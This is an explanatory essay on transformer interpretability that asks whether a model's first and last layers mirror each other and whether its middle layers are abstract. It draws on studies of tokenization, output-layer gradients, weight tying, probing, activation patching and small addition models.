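# Do the first and last layers of a language model mirror each other, and does it compute in tokens or in meanings?

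## From one token to the next: the model's path and the two questions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are often whole words or parts of words, and they come from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. The stack takes in tokens and outputs scores for tokens, but the layers in between may represent the information in another form.

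A common account is that the first layers combine tokens into words and concepts, the middle layers work on the concepts, and the last layers turn concepts back into tokens. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named the first and last steps detokenization and re-tokenization in *Softmax Linear Units*, and warned that the whole picture was very preliminary.

The account claims that the two ends of the model mirror each other and that the middle is abstract, meaning that a representation there stays nearly the same, and has the same effects, when the tokens change but the meaning does not. These claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. A model could combine tokens into words near the input and split words into tokens near the output, yet keep quite separate representations for "sofa" and "couch" throughout. Or it could reach an abstract middle by one mechanism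 and leave it by another.

### Why the pieces need not mean anything

The tokenizer in the 2022 study split "stragglers", the running example here, into three tokens, st|rag|glers. Where a word is split depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, built vocabularies by adapting a data-compression method called byte pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols in the training text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It then recounts and merges again, up to a number of merges the designer chooses. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns symbols including "low" and "er", so it splits "lower", which isn't in the dictionary, into low|er.

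That cut happens to fall between two morphemes, the smallest units of a language that carry meaning. But the procedure uses only counts, and Sennrich and colleagues acknowledged that some of its splits are opaque. For example, a linguist would divide "stragglers" into "straggle", "-er" and "-s", but neither of the tokenizer's two cuts falls at one of those boundaries. The middle piece is an English word unrelated to lagging behind.

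Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, measured how common such mismatches are. They took words with a known stem and affix, such as book+s, and checked whether tokenizers split them at that boundary or elsewhere, as in boo+ks. Precision, which drops when a tokenizer cuts where no morpheme ends, was 0.12 for both the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 tokenizers and 0.23 for the best of the five compared. These are probably the easier cases, since the test left out irregular forms and languages such as Arabic, where stem and inflection interleave.

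They also compared alignment with scores on seven tasks. Alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variance in scores, and the correlation was slightly negative. So badly placed cuts seem to do little harm to models' performance. This is consistent with early layers repairing the cuts, but we can't tell from task scores alone whether models repair them or never needed to.

### One forward pass

Suppose a text ends in "stragglers". The notation below follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

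The tokenizer replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E holds one column per vocabulary token, and the model looks up the columns for "st", "rag" and "glers". Each column is a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, "rag" gets the same vector wherever the token appears, so the vector identifies the token but contains no information about its neighbours.

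These vectors start the residual stream. Each token position has its own vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. With the rescaling steps left out, one layer does this:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Papers usually count layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second block.

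Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a weight A_ij for how much position i should draw on position j, and the weights for each position i add up to one. It then projects each source vector x_j to W_V x_j, sums these projections using the weights, and maps the result back into the stream at position i with another matrix, W_O. In models of this type, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "st" never receives anything from "rag" or "glers". If the model builds one representation of the whole word from its pieces, it can do so only at the position of "glers" or later.

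The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream vector's entries, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Once attention has brought information about "st" and "rag" to the last position, a neuron there can respond to the combination.

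After the last layer the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the final vector into one score per token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of token k. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable, since e² ≈ 7.4. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

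Suppose the model is writing "stragglers" instead of reading it. The first pass must give "st" a high score. In the second pass, the newest position holds "st", and its final vector must favour "rag" over the many other pieces that can follow "st" in English. The third pass must produce "glers". Throughout, the stream must carry the intended word, or at least enough of it to determine the next piece.

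Within one pass, the vector at "st" therefore holds the token just read in the early layers and has to yield the next token by the last layer. So even if the first and last layers mirror each other, they deal with different tokens.

### The mirror claim in three strengths

The weakest version of the mirror claim is that the early and late layers have similar roles, in that both work with information close to the tokens, while the middle layers do so less. This describes only how a layer's role varies with depth, so it would still be true if the early and late layers used unrelated mechanisms.

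A stronger version of the claim is that the early layers map many tokens to one concept and the late layers do the reverse. The forward pass limits how exact this reversal can be. When the model reads "stragglers", all three of the word's tokens are present at once, and attention can combine them in a single pass. Writing the word takes three passes, because each pass produces one token, which is fed back in before the next. The late layers therefore don't run the early layers' steps backwards, though the two operations may still have opposite effects.

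The strongest version concerns weights: the matrices at the output end are the inverse, or the transpose, of those at the input end. For the embedding and unembedding, the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues contains a short argument against expecting an inverse. Take a model with no layers at all. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are

T = W_U W_E

applied to the current token. Such a model can only guess the next token from the present one, and the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token. After "Barack" it should favour "Obama". If W_U simply undid W_E, the model would favour "Barack" again. The product W_U W_E remains as one term in larger transformers, where it seems to carry whatever pair statistics the layers do not supply.

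A simpler obstacle is that the rank of W_U W_E is too low for it to equal the identity matrix over the whole vocabulary, because the vocabulary normally has far more entries than the stream has dimensions.

W_U could, however, be the transpose of W_E. Each token would then have a single vector, which the model would add to the stream when reading the token and compare with the stream when scoring it. Elhage and colleagues looked for overlap by combining the normalized embedding and unembedding matrices of their models and extracting the main directions of variation. Some directions were shared by both matrices and others belonged to only one, so the overlap in those models was partial. Even an exact transpose would settle little about the layers in between, because using the same token vectors at both ends does not make the last layers undo the work of the first.

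The first and last layers could thus have mirrored roles even if their weights don't mirror each other, so evidence for mirrored roles is not evidence for mirrored weights.

### What "token space" can mean

The second question, whether the model's middle layers are abstract, is ambiguous because researchers mean at least three different things when they describe a representation as being in "token space".

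In the labelling sense, the stream contains directions that one can label with vocabulary tokens. Each row of W_U gives one such direction, and other methods give other sets of directions. A direction with such a label is token-indexed, whatever its content.

In the splitting sense, a representation depends on tokens if it changes when the tokenizer splits the word differently. Many words have an alternative segmentation, meaning the same letters can be split into a different set of valid tokens. Some papers call this "retokenization", which is easily confused with the output-side operation. If the vector at the end of "stragglers" differed substantially between two segmentations, and the model then behaved differently, the representation would depend on tokens in a way that a concept should not.

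In the prediction sense, the representation holds only the information needed to choose the next token. The final vector comes closest to this, since W_U converts it directly into the scores. The description fits earlier layers badly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists work that recovered sentence structure and factual associations from the stream, which go well beyond what next-token predictions contain.

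*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model's intermediate layers represented words unrelated to the text it was copying. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They then read the stream with the Jacobian lens, a method that ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly a vector tends to make the model produce them, averaged across many texts. At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the top entries went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven" as depth increased. In the final layers, they switched to the next token of the copied sentence.

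The word "nine" had not appeared in the prompt or the output. The prompt contained 3², the output was about a painting, and the next token was a piece of "crookedly". The direction is indexed by a token, but its content is clearly not a prediction of the next token. There is also no obvious reason why the way the tokenizer splits "crookedly" should affect it, though the experiment did not vary the split.

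The direction may represent the quantity itself or something specific to the English word. If it represents the quantity, the same vector should appear for "9", for German "neun" and for 4 + 5, and should have the same effects in each case. We can't tell from the label which it represents, because the lens can output only vocabulary tokens.

Another result from the same work calls for caution. When the researchers swapped one concept's direction for another's and checked whether the model's answers changed to match, the swap worked best for country names and poorly for number words. They suggested that the model may calculate with small integers somewhere else, or that its working representation of them may not align with the directions labelled by number words.

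### Probes, ablations and patches

Most of the evidence on both questions comes from three methods, and they license different conclusions.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain the information in a form the classifier can extract, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present. The same problem arises when a researcher probes the position of "glers" for the word "stragglers". Few English words end in that piece, so the probe might do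 well from the last token alone, even if there is no whole-word representation.

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. If a behaviour collapses, the model depended on something the component supplied, but it is less clear what that was. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry several facts (that the text is English, which landmark it concerns, that a location comes next), and losing any of them can cause the damage seen in an ablation.

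Ablating a component can also do no damage even when the component matters, because other components sometimes take over its role. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the others made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated component looked much less important than it was.

Activation patching copies an internal value, called an activation, from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation has a causal effect on the answer.

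Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the value it replaces was necessary. The two tests can give different results when a later component needs two inputs together, because restoring either one alone does nothing even though both are necessary.

A patch also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. "Colosseum" and "Louvre" differ in both tokens and meaning, so a successful patch between them cannot show which of the two the copied vector carries. Heimersheim and Nanda mention another source prompt, the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", which keeps the landmark but changes the words. A test of abstraction needs prompt pairs that differ in this way.

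## Theory: what next-token training rewards and what the architecture makes symmetric

At each training step, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text, a loss function measures how little probability the actual token received, and an optimizer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction is the negative of the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. By working out the gradient, we can see which representations training rewards and how strongly it pushes each layer towards tokens.

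### The gradient at the final vector

Call the final vector h, and let u_k be the row of W_U that belongs to token k. The token's logit is then z_k = u_k · h. If the correct next token is c, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative with respect to one logit is p_k, minus 1 if k is the correct token. Since each logit depends on h through u_k, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = Σ_k p_k u_k − u_c

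The sum is an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A training step therefore moves h towards the correct token's vector and away from that average.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and let h = (1, 1). The logits are 1, 1 and −1, so the probabilities are about 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The weighted average of the token vectors is (0.405, 0.468). If B is correct, the gradient is (0.405, −0.532). A step of size 1 against the gradient moves h to (0.595, 1.532), closer to B's direction and further from A's. B's probability rises to about 0.662.

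The probability of C also rises, from 0.063 to 0.079, although C is wrong too. A and C have opposite vectors, so no movement of h can lower both scores. This problem is larger in real models, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than h has dimensions. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured the gradient over the logits in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that 95–99% of its norm, or length, doesn't reach h. They argue that this makes training much less efficient. As evidence, they trained models with lower-rank output layers, which learned more slowly.

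*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) accepts that part of the gradient never reaches h, but disputes the harm. A lower-rank output layer also restricts which scores the model can produce. Halving the rank of the returning gradient alone raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output layer itself raised it by 0.180. The part of the gradient that never reaches h still trains W_U, and in the smaller of the two models, removing it from those updates did more damage than any other change. Both models were tiny (the larger had 2.26 million parameters), so the dispute remains open for models of normal size.

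Even at the last layer, training pushes h in directions that several tokens can share. If "sofa" and "couch" have similar rows in W_U, a step towards "sofa" will often raise the score of "couch" as well. The training signal that enters the layers is therefore coarser than "raise this token and lower all the others".

### How the pressure reaches earlier layers

Only h meets the token vectors directly. The gradient at an earlier layer depends on everything that comes after it. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a gradient g′ that arrives from above becomes

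g = g′ + Jᵀg′

where J describes how the layer's output changes with its input. The term g′ is a copy that passes down the residual connection unchanged, which means that some of the pressure towards tokens reaches every depth. *Backward Lens* made this visible by translating gradients into vocabulary tokens. In one example from *Backward Lens* (2024), the model completed "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona", and the researchers set "Paris" as the new target. "Paris" then appeared in the gradients for most layers' MLP output matrices.

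The term Jᵀg′ depends on what the later layers do with the vector. An early layer can lower the loss by writing something that resembles no token, if later layers convert it into the right scores. The loss is the same as if the early layer had used token-like directions, so training puts only weak pressure on early layers to use them.

Later positions in the text also send gradients back. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote the gradient for a whole text as a double sum. With θ_i for the weights as position i uses them and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, it is

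Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i train position i to predict its own next token. The terms with j > i exist because attention at later positions draws on position i, and they train position i to store information useful for those later predictions.

Wu and colleagues distinguished two ways that information useful for later predictions could end up at position i. In pre-caching, the model computes features there because they help with a later prediction, even though they don't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later. Their experiments pointed mostly to breadcrumbs in small language models, with more pre-caching in larger ones.

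Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identified another route, which they called circuit sharing. All positions use the same weights, so a gradient that never passes through a particular vector can still change how the model computes that vector. For example, a model needs to detect that "stragglers" is plural to give "were" a higher probability than "was" as the next word. Once training has produced weights that compute grammatical number, they are applied at every position, including ones where number makes no difference to the next token. Rofin and colleagues proved that the direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up to the whole gradient.

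How much the losses at later positions shape a vector depends on its depth. Later positions can use a vector only through the attention layers above it. The final vector, h, has none above it, so it affects only the loss on its own prediction. Middle-layer vectors can still reach later positions, so training can also reward them for holding information that helps later predictions. Consistent with this, Rofin and colleagues found that a model of the board game Othello represented squares that mattered for the next move better than squares that didn't, and that the gap grew with depth.

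### Structure that no token names

Good prediction may also require information that no vocabulary token expresses. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to work out the position in the cycle from the bits.

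After "01", the source must be about to emit its random bit. After "10", it is equally likely to be about to emit the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next bit is 0 with probability one half. The bit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but is 0 with probability only one quarter in the second. The next-token probabilities alone do not capture this difference.

The ideal observer tracks a belief state η, which is a probability for each hidden state of the source. On seeing token x, the observer updates it by

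η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sources and recovered the belief states from the stream by linear regression. In one source, many belief states shared the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). But the regression needed the vectors from all layers together and failed on the final layer alone. This fits the gradient argument, since next-token prediction doesn't require the final vector to keep distinctions that leave the next token's probabilities unchanged.

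These sources are far simpler than language, and a transformer doesn't have to store a belief state, because a later position can attend to the original tokens and infer it again. The theory also only partly supports the idea that the middle layers are abstract. A writer who has used "sofa" will probably use it again, so an ideal predictor has to keep track of which word appeared. But "sofa" and "couch" lead to the same predictions about nearly everything else that follows. A model could have one representation of the furniture plus a record of the word, or two separate representations with the same effects. Both would give the same loss, though the shared representation should need fewer weights and less training data.

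### Where a mirror could come from

One candidate is the direct path, the term W_U W_E, which carries bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. For a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues wrote the logits as a sum of paths, and each of them starts at W_E and ends at W_U:

W_U W_E + one term W_U W_O W_V W_E per head, weighted by that head's attention

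This favors matrices that fit each other, but mirrored matrices would fit badly. If W_U is the transpose of W_E, their product is symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". The score of a token after itself is the squared length of its vector, which will usually be among the highest scores. In English, word order matters and words usually don't follow themselves, so the layers of such a model must correct for both problems.

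Residual connections could also create symmetry, because they keep all layers in one shared space and make small changes easy to learn. Many developers add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is smaller when a change is spread over many layers than when it is made in one. We might therefore expect vectors to look like input tokens near the input and output tokens near the output, with a gradual transition in between. This would be a symmetry of roles, which wouldn't require any weights at the two ends to match.

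Weight tying makes the match exact by using one matrix at both ends of the model. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) and *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (Inan, Khosravi and Socher, 2016) recommended it for recurrent networks, the kind of language model that was common before transformers. Inan and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that standard training wastes information and parameters by representing each word separately as an input and as an output.

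The saving in parameters matters most for small models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculated that the two matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters of Pythia 70M but only 9.2% of those of Pythia 2.8B. Developers of larger models often keep the matrices separate. The Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as families that tie them, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as ones that don't.

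### What training does to the two matrices

In untied models, the input and output matrices are separate, so any mirroring between them has to come from training. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input vector with its output vector in several such models and found them largely orthogonal, so the output matrix is far from the transpose of the input matrix.

Lopardo and colleagues looked for looser relationships, using a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. They measured cosine similarity and averaged it over tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They repeated the measurement after rotating one matrix to fit the other, and again after applying the best-fitting linear map.

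| Matrices compared | As they are | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input, untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output, tied matrix | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input, tied matrix | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |

The near-zero value in the "as they are" column is informative only in the top row, the only row that compares matrices from the same model. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating a model's whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same directions. The 0.574 in the top row suggests that some relationships among tokens appear at both ends of the model, even though each token's two vectors are unrelated in direction.

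The other rows show that the tied matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix, as Press and Wolf had already observed in recurrent networks. The gradient helps explain why. The row of W_U for token k moves by −(p_k − y_k)h, times the step size, where y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Every token has a probability above zero, so every row moves at every prediction. The matrix's input role updates only the rows of tokens that occur in the text. In a tied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues attributed about 70% of the shared matrix's gradient norm during the first 1,000 training steps to its output role.

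To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they multiplied the input-side gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are very small and come from a single run per setting. The imbalance may be one of several causes.

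Sharing the matrix also did not bring the early layers closer to the model's predictions. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a lens to translate each layer into predictions, then measured how far these were from the model's final predictions. At the input, the mismatch was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The two models were trained on different versions of a dataset, which may account for some of the gap, and later layers may make up for the tied model's larger mismatch.

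### Reading and writing are different problems

Even a tied model has to go from representing the current token to predicting the next within one pass. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) measured how suddenly this change happens. For each layer, the paper fitted one linear map from the layer's vectors back to the input embeddings and another to the final vectors, then calculated the median angle by which each map rotates the space. In GPT-2 large, which ties its matrices, the rotation to the final vectors fell from 70.5 degrees at the input to 46.3 degrees after the first layer, while the rotation back to the input embeddings rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees. This change is much sharper than we might have expected from residual connections and weight decay, which favor a gradual transition.

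Chang and Bergen also searched for the smallest sets of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to match bigram statistics with a correlation of 0.959. The first layer's MLP held the largest share of them. When they removed these weights from the full model, it produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token.

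So the first layer seems to start on the output while still processing the input, which doesn't fit the idea that early layers only assemble words. But the location of these weights is weaker evidence than their effect, because Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in the first MLP of a randomly initialized model. It may come from the architecture and the training loss more than from what the model learned.

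The input is also a known token, while the output is a probability distribution. Embedding looks up one of a fixed set of vectors, but the final vector h can lie anywhere in the space because it has to determine a score for every token. In the three-token example, h = (1, 1) gave A and B equal scores and matched neither. If the system then samples B, that does not change h, and the model receives B only as the next input token. An exact inverse of the embedding would have to recover one token from h, but in most contexts several continuations are plausible.

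Words of several tokens add another difference between reading and writing, because the model writes them one token at a time. To predict the first token of "stragglers" correctly, it has to give "st" the combined probability of every continuation that starts with that token, including other words. The model therefore has to combine many possible words to write the first token, whereas in reading it combines the tokens of a single word. Fewer words are possible when it predicts the later tokens, because the tokens already written rule out the rest.

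The input and output vocabularies also behave differently in practice when enlarged. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) added entries for multi-token sequences to the input vocabulary, and performance kept improving as the vocabulary grew to 12.8 million entries. Larger output vocabularies could harm smaller models. An input entry for a whole sequence may spare the early layers some of the work of combining its tokens, while a larger output vocabulary gives the model more options to distinguish at every step.

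The strongest version of the mirror claim, that the weights at one end invert or transpose those at the other, is therefore not true in general. Training doesn't produce this relationship in untied models, and in tied models it holds only for the embedding matrices, because the developers imposed it. The weakest version is true, since tokens enter at one end and training most directly rewards predicting tokens at the other. An intermediate version, in which late layers undo the early mapping from tokens to concepts, is possible but not required. A model could achieve the same loss by keeping track of a word's pieces at every layer without ever forming a single representation of the word.

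## Training experiments: changing what the model must output

The training objective doesn't determine whether a model builds one representation of a word or number or handles it piece by piece. Researchers can investigate this by training models on the same problems, changing only the tokens they have to answer in, and comparing the models' internals. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) did this with three-digit addition in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

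The tokenizer determines how much of an answer the model has to produce in one forward pass, although most research treats tokenization as a choice about the model's input. To answer 347 + 231, a model with a single token for "578" must get all three digits right at once, while a model that writes one digit per token has three passes and can use the digits it has already written. Random guessing succeeds one time in 1,000 either way, but three tokens give a more detailed training signal because each digit has its own loss. With a single token, the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on 579 or on 132, so it doesn't reflect how many digits are right or which ones are wrong.

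Baeumel and colleagues hypothesized from this that models work out what the current output token requires and are under no direct pressure to work out more. They call this the minimal computation hypothesis. If it is right, a model that writes a three-digit answer digit by digit should have only the first digit available when it starts to write, while a model that writes whole numbers should have all three.

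### Four kinds of addition model

The models were transformers with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They shared a vocabulary with a token for every number from 0 to 999, so a model could read or write 578 either as one token or as the tokens 5, 7 and 8. The researchers varied the input and output formats separately, which gave four conditions. They trained 720 models, using ten random seeds and 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay in each condition, and computed the loss only on the answer.

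In the main experiment, all numbers had their lowest digit first, so the problem above became 743 + 132 = 875. In this order, no digit of the answer depends on a later digit. The researchers then trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the stream at the equals sign, where the model predicts the first output token.

In models that wrote numbers digit by digit, the probes could recover the units digit, but their accuracy on the other two digits stayed near chance at every layer. In models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. Both patterns held whether the models read the numbers as digits or as wholes, so the contents of the stream depended on the output format, as the hypothesis predicted.

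"All three digits" may overstate what the second group represented. There are only 1,000 possible answers, and the researchers trained and tested each probe on a random split of 5,000 problems, so most answers must have appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe could therefore partly succeed by learning which digits belong to which answer, even if the model had no separate representation of each digit. In models that both read and wrote whole numbers, a linear probe also had trouble with the units digit, though a small non-linear probe did much better. The results are stronger evidence that these models had worked out the whole answer than that they represented it in any particular form.

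The result for digit-by-digit models matters more for the common account of language models. These models reached up to 100% accuracy, but the probes found no sign of the complete answer before the models began writing it. Evidently, a model can produce a correct multi-token answer without first forming a single representation of it, at least if it can work out the answer one token at a time.

Baeumel and colleagues say these models have no gradient pressure to represent later digits, but that is true only of the loss at the equals sign. The losses on the second and third digits also send gradients back to that position, so the models could have learned to compute the tens digit early and store it for the next pass. They apparently didn't, probably because the next pass can use all four layers to compute it.

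### How far the output format explains accuracy

The paper also claims that output tokenization drives performance. The table shows the average share of test problems answered correctly in each condition. The averages are taken over the five checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that the researchers chose to probe because they were the most accurate.

| | Writes digits | Writes whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
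| Reads digits | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Reads whole numbers | 0.986 | 0.853 |

In these checkpoints, the input format affected accuracy about as much as the output format. On average, switching the output from digits to whole numbers lowered accuracy by 0.072, and switching the input lowered it by 0.075. The two mixed conditions were almost equal, and only the models that used whole numbers at both ends did clearly worse.

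A likely reason is that the worst condition never splits numbers into digits, so 347 and 342 start as unrelated symbols and the model must learn from training how they are related. Using digits in either the input or the output would provide some of that information.

The case that output format matters rests mainly on how reliably each kind of model trains, which selecting the best checkpoints hides. With the learning rate and weight decay that Baeumel and colleagues chose for their comparison, the models that wrote digits had similar training curves whichever way they read the numbers, and so did the models that wrote whole numbers. But in both mixed conditions, the most accurate checkpoints came from a learning rate ten times higher. The output format clearly affects how hard the task is to learn, but the evidence that the input format hardly matters is weaker.

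Evidence from large models is indirect, because they normally use the same tokenizer for input and output. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have tokens for multi-digit numbers, while Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits. Baeumel and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found that large models with multi-digit tokens had three separate pathways for arithmetic, one per digit position, while models with single-digit tokens had only one. This fits their hypothesis but can't show whether the input or the output tokens are responsible. The difference in tokenization also complicates comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning it.

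### When the first token depends on later ones

A model writing a sum lowest digit first can work out the units digit while ignoring the other digits, but it can't sensibly choose "st" as the first token of "stragglers" without some information about which word fits.

Baeumel and colleagues created a similar dependence by repeating the experiment with the highest digit, the hundreds, written first. That digit depends on whether the tens produce a carry. The loss at the equals sign still covers only one digit, but the model needs information about digits it will write later. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at the last layer for models that wrote digit by digit, where chance is about 0.10.

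| Digit of the answer | Model reads | Lowest digit first | Highest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | digits | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Second | whole numbers | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Third | digits | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Third | whole numbers | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The later digits became more readable, as the researchers expected. They explain this as a by-product of producing the first digit, which the model can't get right without some information about the second. They suggest that such by-products may be fragile, because no loss at that position requires the model to get the later digits fully right.

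This explanation works better for models that read digits than for models that read whole numbers. The first digit requires only the carry, which reveals little about the digit below it. If digits are evenly distributed, knowing whether the tens produce a carry raises the chance of guessing the tens digit correctly from 10% to about 19%. The 29% for models that read digits is not far above that, but the 69% for models that read whole numbers is. These models represented much more of the answer than the first digit required, although both groups had the same output format and answered every test problem correctly. So with this digit order, what the models represented also depended heavily on the input format. Perhaps the models that read whole numbers added them as quantities, which would make all the digits available together, but the experiment doesn't test this.

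### Earlier evidence that models prepare for later tokens

Two studies from 2024 had already found information in the stream that goes beyond the next token. To measure how much of it comes from pre-caching, Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with myopic training, which blocks all gradients from each prediction to the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training never adjusts the vectors there to help later predictions.

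They first built a task that a small model can hardly solve without preparation. The input is a sequence of random numbers x_n. At each position, the correct output is

y_n = Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10·x_{n−i}) with probability p, and y_n = x_n otherwise

The input also tells the model which case applies. A two-layer transformer can solve the task if every position computes the sine of its own number in the first layer and later positions add up the stored sines in the second. Computing this sine doesn't help a position produce its own output, but ordinary models computed it anyway, and probes could read it after the first layer. This held even with p = 0.01, when there is a roughly 90% chance that no later position needs a given sine. With p = 0.3, the loss (divided by p) was 0.003 for ordinary models and 1.03 for myopic ones, which is not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

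In natural language, the effect was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier tokens reached 5.33. So most of the benefit of context didn't require preparing for later tokens. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, those runs started from models already trained the ordinary way, so the myopic versions may have lost some abilities from the switch in training method.

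Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap in a 2026 follow-up. They trained very small models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need preparation. Their method may also have been more restrictive, because they describe blocking gradients after the model computes the keys and values that attention uses to read earlier positions, whereas Wu and colleagues let later predictions train the weights that compute them.

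Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the stream into many labelled directions, or features. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from the stream. The map relied more on features that mainly affected the next prediction than on those that mainly affected later ones. Reading a future token from the stream is therefore weak evidence that the model prepared it, because the features needed for the next token may also be informative about the tokens after it.

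How far ahead this information reaches also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' internal computations into discrete codes and measured how much the codes revealed about later output. Models trained on text from an artificial grammar had information mainly about the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths, the amount of information about later tokens stayed comparatively high.

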